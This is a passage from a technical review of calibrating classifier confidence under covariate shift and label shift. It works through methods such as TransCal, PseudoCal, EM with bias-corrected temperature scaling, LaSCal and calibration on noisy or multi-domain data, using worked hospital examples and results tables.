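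|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, 12 pairs | 23.0 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 13.7 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-Sketch | 19.7 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| VisDA | 30.5 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| Amazon reviews, 12 pairs | 16.7 | 9.2 | – | 5.9 | 2.2 |

TransCal had the lowest ECE in every row among the methods that didn't use target labels. On six of the Office-Home pairs, removing either the exponent or the variance correction raised average ECE by 1 to 3 points with each of three domain adaptation methods. The temperature fitted with target labels still gave a much lower ECE, so most of TransCal's remaining calibration error came from choosing the wrong temperature.

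In these tests, Park and colleagues' method did no better overall than ordinary temperature scaling, although it had done well in their own experiments. TransCal's results also varied when other researchers tested it. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, TransCal cut a ResNet-50's ECE on paintings from 33.1 to 17.1 points, but raised LeNet's ECE on SVHN slightly, from 61.9 without any calibrator to 63.7.

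### When weighted calibration carries a guarantee

Gupta and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simpler calibrator that sorts examples into bins and replaces each confidence with the weighted accuracy of its bin:

accuracy in bin b = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The sums run over the source examples in the bin, and yᵢ is 1 or 0. The theorem is for two-class problems, but a developer can apply it to confidence by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two classes.

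The guarantee requires covariate shift and known weights between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. If the bins hold similar numbers of source examples, then with probability at least 1 − α the error in every bin is at most

c (U/L)² √(B log(6B/α) / 2n)

where B is the number of bins, n is the number of labelled source examples and c is a constant. The error shrinks towards zero as n grows, whatever the distribution of the data. However, the bound is very cautious about unequal weights. In the example, U/L = 16, so the bound is 256 times larger than it would be with equal weights. The effective sample size suggests a far smaller loss of precision.

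If the estimated weights converge to the correct values as the unlabelled datasets grow, the calibrator still becomes calibrated in the limit. The developer has to justify assuming that they converge. Weighted temperature scaling has no such guarantee for arbitrary distributions, even with perfect weights, because one temperature may not fit every confidence level. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues recommend some form of binning as the last step of calibration.

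### Where weighting breaks down

Weighting cannot estimate accuracy on target inputs that have no counterpart in the source data. Suppose the weighted accuracy at some confidence is 0.66, but 30% of the target images at that confidence are of a kind absent from the source. The classifier's true accuracy could then be anywhere from 0.46, if it gets all of those images wrong, to 0.76, if it gets them all right, and the source labels cannot narrow this range.

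The average weight can show whether the source data miss part of the target distribution. True weights average 1 over the source data if those data cover every kind of target input, and 0.7 if they miss 30% of the target. A developer can only use this check before normalising the weights, because normalising sets the average to 1. An estimated average is only a rough guide, since the discriminator may also be wrong.

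When inputs are merely rare in the source data, weighting makes the estimates depend heavily on a few examples. If only 10 of the 1,000 source photographs were blurred, each would need a weight of 80 to represent a target that is 80% blurred. The effective sample size would be about 16, and one more wrong answer among the blurred photographs would lower the estimated accuracy by 8 points. Pampari and Ermon found that weighted calibration can do worse than unweighted calibration when the calibration set is small. A developer should calculate the effective sample size for each range of confidence that matters, because it can be very small near the decision threshold even when the overall figure is large.

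If p(y|x) changes, even perfect weights give the wrong answer. In the earlier X-ray example, every X-ray with the shadow has the same weight, so the estimated probability of pneumonia would stay at 75% even if the true probability had risen to 92%. A large effective sample size would not reveal the error.

Wang and colleagues mention similar limits for TransCal. They expect it to perform poorly if the datasets still differ greatly after domain adaptation, or if either dataset is too small to estimate the weights. They did not test it under label shift.

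### Calibrating without weights

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2024) avoid weights in *Pseudo-Calibration* by building a labelled set from the target images. Their method, PseudoCal, works as follows:

1. Let the classifier label the target images. These labels are called pseudo-labels.
2. Blend pairs of target images, and give each blend the pseudo-label of the image that contributes more to it.
3. Fit a temperature on the blended images.

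PseudoCal has to blend the images because the classifier's predictions on the original images always match its own pseudo-labels, so temperature scaling on those images would push every confidence towards 1. On the blended images, the predictions sometimes differ from the pseudo-labels, and the method assumes that this happens about as often as the classifier misclassifies real target images. *Expectation Consistency Loss* notes that PseudoCal depends mainly on how closely the blended images resemble the target data.

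The expectation consistency loss (ECL) only requires inputs with the same confidence to have the same average accuracy in the source and target datasets, rather than requiring the whole distributions to match. If a model is calibrated on the source, this is enough to keep it calibrated on the target.

The method retrains the classifier to satisfy this condition:

1. Train an extra output layer on labelled source data to predict whether the classifier is right about a given input.
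2. Group source and target inputs by the classifier's confidence.
3. In each group, compare the average predicted accuracy of the source inputs, āₛ, with that of the target inputs, āₜ.
4. Add the differences to the ordinary training loss as a penalty, Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) |āₛ,ⱼ − āₜ,ⱼ|, where nⱼ/n is the share of target inputs in group j.

In the example of clear and blurred photographs, the two averages at confidence 0.9 are 0.90 and 0.66, so the penalty at that confidence is 0.24. The classifier can remove this penalty by giving clear photographs a confidence of 0.98 and blurred ones 0.58. A single temperature would do worse because it would give both kinds the same confidence.

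The result depends on whether the extra layer estimates accuracy correctly on target inputs, although it was trained only on source labels. If it overestimates accuracy on blurred photographs, the penalty will be too small. Training could also reduce the differences the extra layer detects between the two datasets without making the confidences more accurate.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* compares the methods on digits, ImageNet-Sketch and PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The digit and PACS tests used one kind of image as the target and the rest as the source. The table gives ECE in percentage points for some of the networks.

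| Target (network) | No calibrator | Temperature scaling | TransCal | PseudoCal | ECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (LeNet) | 27.3 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| SVHN (LeNet) | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 |
| PACS paintings (ResNet-50) | 33.1 | 31.9 | 17.1 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| PACS cartoons (Wide ResNet-50) | 25.4 | 25.2 | 23.7 | 16.2 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (ViT-L) | 55.8 | 53.7 | 32.7 | 15.7 | 12.9 |

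ECL had a lower ECE than PseudoCal in 23 of 24 combinations of target and network, but in 14 of those the difference was less than one point. Its clearest advantage was on SVHN, where its ECE was still more than 20 points. ECL changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +2.1 points.

PseudoCal may be more practical for a developer who wants to keep an existing classifier, since it only fits a temperature. ECL requires retraining the network with target images, which may be worth the effort if PseudoCal does poorly on a small labelled target sample. Both methods rely on assumptions about the shift, and such a sample is the only direct check.

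### Adapting the classifier itself

Unlabelled target data can also make the classifier more accurate, but may not improve its calibration. On Office-Home, Office-31 and ImageNet-Sketch, Wang and colleagues found that domain-adapted networks were more accurate than networks trained only on source data, but had higher ECE.

An adapted network's calibration error seems to depend on the details of training. Wang and colleagues used a domain adaptation method called CDAN with a ResNet-50 on 12 Office-Home pairs, and Pampari and Ermon used the same method, network and pairs. Before calibration, average ECE was about 0.28 in Wang and colleagues' study and 0.10 in Pampari and Ermon's. A developer should therefore measure an adapted network's calibration rather than rely on published figures for the same method.

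A simpler form of adaptation changes only the batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal features using averages and variances from the training data. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) reports that recalculating these statistics from batches of test images improved calibration on corrupted images. Blur or noise can change the features of many images in a similar way, and new statistics can undo part of that change. They are less likely to help when the images show something unfamiliar, such as a new breed of dog.

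Other methods adjust a network until its predictions on the target data have lower entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is highest when all classes have the same probability and zero when one class has a probability of 1, so lowering it tends to raise confidence. Suppose a classifier gives some images a 60% probability of showing a cat and 40% of showing a dog, and 60% of them do show cats. Minimising entropy pushes the probability of "cat" towards 100% for all of these images, including those that show dogs. The classifier stays calibrated only if its accuracy rises as much as its confidence.

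### Adapted vision-language models

Jiang and colleagues measured this effect in CLIP, which had become much less well calibrated after adaptation to unlabelled test images. They looked only at ImageNet-A images whose predicted class stayed the same after adaptation. Accuracy on these images could not change, so better predictions could not explain any gain in confidence. The table gives results for four adaptation methods.

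| Method | Images with the same prediction | Rise in confidence | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 83% | 12.9 points | 10.5 points |
| TPS | 66% | 29.7 points | 20.3 points |
| TDA | 90% | 8.8 points | 8.6 points |
| DPE | 61% | 29.5 points | 19.2 points |

The methods work differently. For example, TPT adjusts the text prompt, while TDA stores features from earlier test images. But all of them made CLIP more confident in answers it had already given.

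The researchers' remedy uses the original model's entropy as a lower limit for each image:

1. Run the original CLIP and the adapted version on the image, and calculate the entropy of both predictions.
2. If the adapted prediction has lower entropy, divide its logits by the smallest temperature that restores the original entropy.
3. Otherwise, leave the adapted prediction unchanged.

This needs no labels and never changes the predicted class, so it keeps the gain in accuracy. The next table gives averages over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, with ECE in percentage points. The original CLIP had an accuracy of 57.2% and an ECE of 5.0.

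| Method | Accuracy | ECE after adaptation | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE with the entropy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 59.8% | 12.1 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| TPS | 63.2% | 28.5 | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| TDA | 58.5% | 10.9 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| DPE | 63.9% | 22.4 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| DLAE | 64.1% | 21.5 | 10.3 | 6.7 |

The entropy limit removed most of the added calibration error. With DPE, for example, CLIP gained almost 7 points of accuracy while its ECE rose by less than 2. However, none of the adapted versions matched the original model's average ECE.

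The method also assumes that the original model's uncertainty was about right. On Caltech101, CLIP was underconfident and adaptation with DPE had corrected this, but the entropy limit counteracted the correction and raised ECE from 1.7 to 5.4 points. A developer can check for this problem by measuring the original model's signed gap on a few labelled target images before applying the limit.

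## Recalibrating when class frequencies change

Weighting source inputs requires a ratio for every kind of input, but correcting for label shift requires only one per class, because only the class frequencies change. A developer who knows the new frequencies can correct the classifier's probabilities with simple arithmetic. If the new frequencies are unknown, the developer can often estimate them from unlabelled data. The correction requires a calibrated source model, and it can make calibration worse if something other than the class frequencies has changed.

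### The correction

Suppose a classifier reads scans at hospital A, where half the patients have a certain disease, and gives each patient a probability of disease of either 0.80 or 0.20. It gives 0.80 to 80% of the patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, so it is calibrated. At hospital B, only 10% of patients have the disease, but the disease looks the same on a scan. Besides real differences between hospitals, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists the season and the way developers select their training patients as common causes of such changes in prevalence.

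By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y)p(y) at hospital A, and q(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y)q(y) at hospital B. The factor p(x|y) is the same in both, so dividing one by the other removes it:

q(y|x) = w(y)p(y|x) / Σₖ w(k)p(k|x), where w(y) = q(y)/p(y)

The weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for disease and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for no disease. For a flagged patient, the weighted values are 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16 for disease and 0.20 × 1.8 = 0.36 for no disease, so the corrected probability of disease is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31. For the other patients, the probability of disease falls from 0.20 to 0.03.

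The correction amounts to adding log w(y) to each class's logit. Temperature scaling cannot do this, because it never moves a two-class probability from one side of 0.5 to the other.

Top-label calibration error can be zero even when a change in prevalence has made a classifier miscalibrated. The uncorrected classifier is right on 80% of patients with the disease and 80% of those without it, so its accuracy is 80% at any prevalence. Its confidence in the predicted class is also always 0.80, so its top-label expected calibration error (ECE) is zero at both hospitals. Yet the probability of disease it gives flagged patients at hospital B is 49 points too high, an error that class-wise calibration error detects.

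### Estimating the new class frequencies

The first method uses the classifier's known error rates. Under label shift, the classifier still flags 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of the others. If it flags 26% of the patients at hospital B, the prevalence q must satisfy

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.26

which gives q = 0.10. With more classes, this becomes a system of equations, which the developer solves by inverting the confusion matrix, a table of predicted against correct classes on source data. Lipton and colleagues popularized the method in machine learning in 2018, but Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, traces it to earlier work on estimating class frequencies.

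The estimate is noisier than the share of flagged patients, because solving for q divides the sampling error in that share by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With 200 unlabelled scans the estimated prevalence would be 0.10 ± 0.10, and with 2,000 it would be 0.10 ± 0.03. A classifier that barely separates the classes would need far more scans to be as precise.

The second method, which Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, is expectation maximization (EM). It uses the probabilities themselves:

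1. Start with the source class frequencies.
2. Correct every target prediction with Bayes' rule, using the current estimate of the target frequencies.
3. Average the corrected predictions. The averages are the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

At hospital B, the estimated prevalence falls from 0.50 to 0.36, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.18, and settles at 0.10. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves that the likelihood EM maximises is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at a local maximum.

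### Why the source model must be calibrated first

Suppose the classifier makes the same decisions but is overconfident, giving probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.80 and 0.20. EM then converges to a prevalence of 0.23, and the corrected probability for a flagged patient is 0.85 instead of 0.31. The confusion matrix method still finds the right prevalence, because it uses only the predicted classes. But applying the correct weights to 0.95 gives 0.68, more than twice the true value. Miscalibration can therefore distort both the estimate of the class frequencies and the correction itself.

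*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) gives a similar two-class example, in which EM's target, the maximum likelihood estimate, has an error proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. The paper also shows that, with unlimited data, calibration of the whole probability vector is enough to guarantee a correct estimate, but class-wise calibration is not.

Alexandari and colleagues tested which calibrator to use before EM. They suspected that temperature scaling leaves a systematic bias, such as an average predicted probability of 30% for a class that makes up 20% of the data. Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) adds an offset for each class:

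softmax(z/T + b)

The table gives the median squared error between the estimated and correct class weights for some of the tests, which used test sets resampled to create label shift. The CIFAR rows are for the strongest shift. The retinopathy data are eye scans, and the shift raises the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 90%.

| Data | Method | No calibrator | Temperature scaling | BCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
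| CIFAR-10 | EM | 0.0080 | 0.0069 | 0.0002 |
| | Confusion matrix | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 |
| CIFAR-100 | EM | 1.72 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| | Confusion matrix | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Retinopathy | EM | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| | Confusion matrix | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.014 |

EM was worse than the confusion matrix method in all three rows without a calibrator, and better in all three with BCTS. The difference between temperature scaling and BCTS would not have been visible in source ECE. On CIFAR-10, source ECE was 1.0% with temperature scaling and 0.9% with BCTS, but EM's error was about 30 times smaller with BCTS.

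EM also needs the source class frequencies, and getting them by counting labels can greatly reduce accuracy. If the model's average prediction for a class is 30% but EM starts from the true 20%, it will estimate a shift even when nothing has changed. On the retinopathy data, with half the eyes healthy, EM after temperature scaling lowered accuracy by 65 points when it started from label counts, but raised it by almost 3 points when it started from the model's average predictions on held-out source data. After BCTS, both starting points gave the same gain of 4.6 points, because fitting the offsets makes the average predictions match the label counts.

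Newer work still separates calibration from estimation. In *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, Jeong, An and colleagues (2026) track changing class frequencies in a stream of data and use a separate calibrated classifier only to estimate them. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports better estimates than EM's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but two easy image datasets are weak evidence for replacing EM.

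### Guarantees under label shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, prove a guarantee that does not depend on the source model being calibrated. Their method sorts predictions into bins, measures how often each class occurs in each bin on source data, and applies the Bayes correction to those frequencies. The error in a bin, summed over the classes, is at most

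2κε + 2δ/w_min

where ε is the error of the source frequencies in that bin, δ is the largest error in any class weight, w_min is the smallest nonzero weight, and κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest nonzero one. Both ε and δ shrink as the datasets grow, so the corrected probabilities become calibrated in the limit.

The bound is cautious. At hospital B, where κ is 9, it is 18 times the source error. But if the developer had measured 0.82 instead of 0.80 at hospital A, the corrected probability would be 0.34 instead of 0.31, so an error of 2 points would grow to only about 3.

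With many classes, calibrating the whole probability vector requires too many bins. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest prediction sets instead, which list several classes and contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the class weights are known, a weighted version of the method guarantees this probability on the target data. If the weights are estimated, the guarantee holds only as the sample size grows to infinity.

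Another version sets a separate threshold for each class instead of using weights, so that the sets contain the correct class for at least 90% of the examples of every class. They then also do so for at least 90% of all examples, whatever the class frequencies. However, this method produces larger sets when the classes overlap, and the developer needs enough labelled source examples of each class.

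### LaSCal

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, estimate calibration error on the target data without target labels. For each bin and class c, they estimate how often the class occurs there:

share of c in the bin = w(c) × (share of source examples that are in the bin and belong to c) / (share of target examples in the bin)

At hospital A, 40% of all patients are flagged and have the disease. At hospital B, 26% of all patients are flagged, and the disease is 0.2 times as common as at A. The estimated share of flagged patients at B who have the disease is therefore 0.2 × 0.40/0.26 = 0.31, so the classifier's predicted probability of 0.80 is 49 percentage points too high. LaSCal then chooses the temperature that minimizes the total estimated calibration error.

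The table gives class-wise calibration error, computed from squared gaps, summed over classes and multiplied by 100. Each figure averages four networks. The source classes had unequal frequencies, and the researchers made the target classes equally common. TransCal is the covariate shift method from the previous section.

| Data | No calibrator | Temperature scaling | TransCal | BCTS with EM | LaSCal |
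|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 56.4 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| iWildCam | 19.4 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

LaSCal's large lead on CIFAR-100 should be treated with some caution. Popordanoska and colleagues note that it chose much higher temperatures there than other methods, and suspect the optimization is the cause. A very high temperature pushes every probability towards 1%. With 100 equally common target classes, such predictions are well calibrated but useless for telling the classes apart. LaSCal's objective does not penalise this, so a developer should also check a proper score.

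LaSCal also fits only a temperature, so it could lower a flagged patient's score at hospital B from 0.80 towards 0.50 but never to 0.31. Its error estimator may be more useful than its calibrator. On Camelyon tissue slides, the estimate stayed close to the true error as the ratio of negative to positive slides moved from 5:1 to 1:4. It was too high with 1,000 examples, and Popordanoska and colleagues suggest using about 4,000 for an accurate estimate.

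### Tests from 2026

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) used five real text datasets, again resampled to change the class frequencies. They mainly tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. Jev has no training data for these tasks, so they used its average predictions as the source frequencies.

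On posts labelled for hate speech, Jev's average ECE under shift was 0.271. EM alone lowered it to 0.254, and BCTS followed by EM lowered it to 0.071. Most of the improvement came from correcting errors that existed before the shift. In 31 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, shift raised ECE more with temperature scaling alone than without it. On two datasets, starting EM from the true class frequencies made calibration worse than no correction for every model without task training, which is consistent with Alexandari and colleagues' warning.

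These tests are constructed so that label shift holds. Afrin and Shihab also tried EM on natural changes of task for language models that grade answers. Under artificial label shift, EM lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, while using the correct class ratio gave 0.173. Between real tasks, EM gave a worse Brier score than the raw probabilities in 49% of cases. A temperature fitted on 16 labelled target examples was worse than the raw probabilities in 9% of cases.

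### Is it really label shift?

The direction of cause and effect is the first clue to which kind of shift has occurred. A disease causes its symptoms, so label shift is plausible when an outbreak makes the disease more common. Moreo associates covariate shift with predicting effects from causes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the example of weather forecasting, where today's atmosphere causes tomorrow's rain, so it makes no sense to assume that rain becomes more or less frequent while the distribution of atmospheric conditions for each outcome stays the same.

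Causal direction alone doesn't show whether only the class frequencies have changed, because a new scanner or referral policy can also change the scans within each class. The table shows four possible differences at hospital B. In the second row, hospital B receives fewer patients with suspicious scans, but a given scan implies the same probability of disease as before. In the third, a new scanner makes the classifier flag 70% of patients with the disease and 30% of the others. In the fourth, those shares are 90% and 50%. In all four rows, the classifier's original probability of disease for flagged patients is 0.80.

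| What differs at hospital B | Flagged | Estimated prevalence | True prevalence | Corrected probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | 26% | 10% | 10% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Which scans arrive (covariate shift) | 26% | 10% | 36% | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Prevalence and scanner | 34% | 23% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Scanner only | 70% | 83% | 50% | 0.95 | 0.64 |

The first two rows have identical unlabelled data, but the correction is exactly right in one and off by 49 points in the other. When prevalence and scanner both change, as in many medical transfers, the correction reduces the error here, but only to 34 points. When only the scanner changes, the correction makes a moderate error worse.

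As in the earlier X-ray example, unlabelled data can sometimes rule out pure label shift. Here, it does so if hospital B flags clearly fewer than 20% or clearly more than 80% of its patients. With a finer range of outputs, the developer can check whether any mixture of the two classes' source histograms reproduces the target histogram. A clear mismatch means that something other than the class frequencies has changed. These checks can miss some changes. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026), the target's annotation standard could not record one of the classes. Estimating class frequencies did not reveal this, and the researchers had to learn it from the documentation.

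A few labels make it much easier to tell label shift from covariate shift. Among 20 flagged patients at hospital B, about 6 should have the disease under label shift and about 16 under covariate shift. Labels from patients with the disease also show whether the classifier still flags 80% of them.

Some shifts involving both changes may still be manageable. LaSCal beat source-fitted temperature scaling on wildlife photographs from new cameras and reviews by new customers, where the researchers had also changed the class frequencies. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses a simpler correction that requires labels. It adds one offset b to every logit, chosen so that the average probability equals the prevalence in a labelled pilot group. If b were set using the true prevalence, flagged patients would get probabilities of 0.31, 0.80, 0.25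 and 0.67 in the four rows, all within 5 points of the truth.

A pilot of 200 randomly chosen patients would measure a prevalence of 10% to within about 4 percentage points. The audit uses separate groups of patients to fit the offset, set the decision thresholds and evaluate the result, so a hospital that does all three needs more labels than it would to fit the offset alone.

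## Fitting the calibrator on shifted or varied data

Importance weighting and class-frequency corrections need inputs from the target distribution, which a developer usually doesn't have before deployment. The developer can still prepare for a shift by fitting the calibrator on more varied data, such as damaged copies of the source images or labelled data from several hospitals. This can greatly reduce overconfidence on shifts that resemble the calibration data, but it sometimes worsens calibration on ordinary inputs.

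### Adding noise to the calibration set

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, damage the calibration images with Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount:

1. Choose ten noise strengths, so that the classifier's accuracy falls in equal steps from its normal level to chance.
2. Pick one of the strengths at random for each calibration image and add noise of that strength. The label stays the same.
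3. Fit any standard calibrator on the noisy images.

One argument for the method is that real shifts combine many small changes, whose sum should look roughly Gaussian. This argument is loose because a new camera angle, for example, does not change each pixel independently, so the evidence for the method has to come from its test results.

The tests used CIFAR-10 images that the researchers had rotated, sheared, moved or zoomed, and ImageNet images with Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions. The table gives mean ECE over these shifts for six of the 11 networks. "Clean" and "noisy" refer to the calibration set.

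| Network | No calibrator | Temperature scaling, clean | Temperature scaling, noisy | Isotonic regression, clean | Isotonic regression, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.088 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
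| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.049 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.181 | 0.046 |

For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on the clean set, halved ECE, and fitting on the noisy set instead cut it by another two thirds. Fitting on the noisy set worked better than fitting on the clean set for nine of the 11 networks with temperature scaling and for all 11 with isotonic regression.

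For VGG19 on ImageNet, however, a temperature fitted on noisy images raised ECE from 0.045 to 0.093, which is worse than using no calibrator. This network may be more overconfident under Gaussian noise than under the other corruptions, which would make the fitted temperature too high for them.

Ordinary temperature scaling worsened MobileNetV2's calibration, raising ECE from 0.063 to 0.143. Fitting the temperature on the noisy set instead reversed only about half of that increase. Ordinary scaling also worsened EfficientNet-B7's calibration. The cause may again be underconfidence on clean images.

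Two features of the tests favour the noisy set. First, some test shifts were extreme, which suits a calibrator fitted on badly damaged images. The strongest shearing, for example, reduced accuracy almost to chance. Second, each ECE pools ten strengths of shift, so underconfidence on mild shifts can cancel overconfidence on strong ones within a bin. ObjectNet avoids the first problem because its photographs are real, and the noisy set also lowered a ResNet-50's ECE there with every calibrator.

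### The cost on clean images

Tomani and colleagues report that when temperature scaling was fitted on noisy images, ECE on clean ImageNet images was about as high as without a calibrator. Isotonic regression, also fitted on noisy images, kept ECE on clean images close to that of the best standard calibrators.

The difference probably comes from isotonic regression's greater flexibility. In the earlier mixture of clean and shifted inputs, no single temperature suited both. Isotonic regression could correct both by mapping the clean inputs' confidence of 0.95 to 0.90 and the shifted inputs' 0.92 to 0.66. This works only if clean and shifted inputs have different confidences.

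Isotonic regression hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet. A version that always preserves the predicted class had somewhat higher ECE under small shifts.

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, use a dataset's difficulty to explain why fitting a calibrator on noisy images worsens calibration on clean ones. They define difficulty as the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of right ones. They built calibration sets of varying difficulty by selecting unaltered ImageNet images. ECE on ordinary test images was lowest when the calibration set was about as difficult as the test set, and rose when the calibration set was much easier or harder. Noise makes a calibration set harder than clean test data, so the calibrator lowers confidence too much on clean images.

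### Matching the strength of the shift

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, use one known corruption at increasing strength. They pixelate the calibration images at five severities and also keep the clean images, which gives six labelled sets. A developer can use these sets in two ways:

- **Combine all levels.** Fit one temperature on the union of the six sets. This needs no target data.
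- **Choose the closest level.** Fit a separate temperature on each set in advance. When unlabelled target images arrive, compute the classifier's average confidence on them and use the temperature from the set with the most similar average. A sample of 100 target images worked about as well as the full set.

On other artificial corruptions, combining the levels helped at high severity but made calibration worse than ordinary temperature scaling at low severity. Choosing the closest level avoided this problem. The choice of corruption for the calibration set made little difference.

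The next table gives ECE in percentage points on other shifts. The Office-Home and VisDA networks had already gone through domain adaptation, and the VisDA row averages six adaptation methods.

| Test data | No calibrator | Temperature scaling | TransCal | All levels | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, matched version | 8.8 | 4.8 | 12.3 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.3 | 16.1 | 52.2 | 15.9 | 10.7 |
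| Office-Home, 12 pairs | 14.0 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| VisDA | 22.8 | 23.0 | 27.2 | 14.1 | 17.2 |

Choosing the closest level worked best on sketches, where pixelated photographs were a useful substitute. On Office-Home it did slightly worse than ordinary temperature scaling. The two methods had identical ECE on four of the 12 pairs, which suggests that the clean set was the closest one for those pairs. One was the shift from artworks to clip art, where ECE was 28 points. The network was often wrong there, but its average confidence looked normal, perhaps because domain adaptation had raised it.

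Average confidence is also likely to be misleading when the target contains new subtypes. In Su and colleagues' ImageNet-25 test, confidence fell only about 60% as much on unseen subtypes as it did under a corruption that reduced accuracy by the same amount. Choosing a corruption by matching average confidence would therefore select one that is too mild, and the temperature fitted on it would be too low.

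Zou and colleagues' own method mixes two calibrators and needs no altered images:

1. Fit one calibrator on the ordinary calibration set.
2. Build a hard set with ten wrong answers for every right one, by keeping all the misclassified images and a few of the others. Fit a second calibrator on it.
3. Divide the classifier's average confidence on unlabelled target data by its average confidence on the calibration set. Call the result α.
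4. Give the first calibrator's logits a weight of α and the second's a weight of 1 − α, and add them.

Suppose the ordinary set gives a temperature of 1.25, the hard set gives 5, and average confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.60. Then α is 0.75, and the logits are multiplied by 0.75/1.25 + 0.25/5 = 0.65, which corresponds to a temperature of 1.54. On source data α is about 1, so the ordinary calibrator applies and calibration on clean images does not get worse.

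Zou and colleagues report that this generally improved three standard calibrators on shifted benchmarks. The correction is still likely to be too small for a network that stays confident, because α falls only as far as confidence does. The hard set can also be tiny. A classifier that gets 950 of 1,000 calibration images right makes 50 errors, so its hard set has 55 images.

### Calibrating on several real datasets

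Labelled data from other hospitals, cameras or image styles can include changes that adding noise cannot reproduce. In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on some image styles, fitted calibrators on others, and tested them on a style not used in either step. For Office-Home they trained on one style and calibrated on two. For DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles, they trained on two and calibrated on three.

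The simplest version fits one temperature on images from all the calibration styles. Another version groups the calibration images into eight or nine clusters by their network features and fits a temperature for each cluster. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest cluster. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

| Target | No calibrator | Temperature from training styles | One temperature from other styles | Nearest cluster | Temperature from target labels |
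|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, average | 8.7 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| Office-Home, photographs | 4.9 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| DomainNet, average | 17.0 | 16.9 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| DomainNet, sketches | 16.7 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| DomainNet, photographs | 11.8 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 2.3 |

On DomainNet, a single temperature fitted on images from styles other than the training and target styles reduced average ECE by more than half, while one fitted on the training styles barely reduced it.

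The gains were largest for styles that lie between the others, such as sketches. Gong and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since a style at either end of the range from crude drawings to photographs has fewer styles similar to it. For photographs, a single temperature fitted on the other styles calibrated the networks worse than using no calibrator, on both datasets. Photographs are probably easier for the networks than drawings, so a temperature fitted on drawings lowers confidence too much.

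A pooled temperature can also be right on average and wrong for every individual dataset. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, describe a diagnostic model that 20 hospitals use and a 21st is about to adopt. Their method learns how the right temperature depends on the input:

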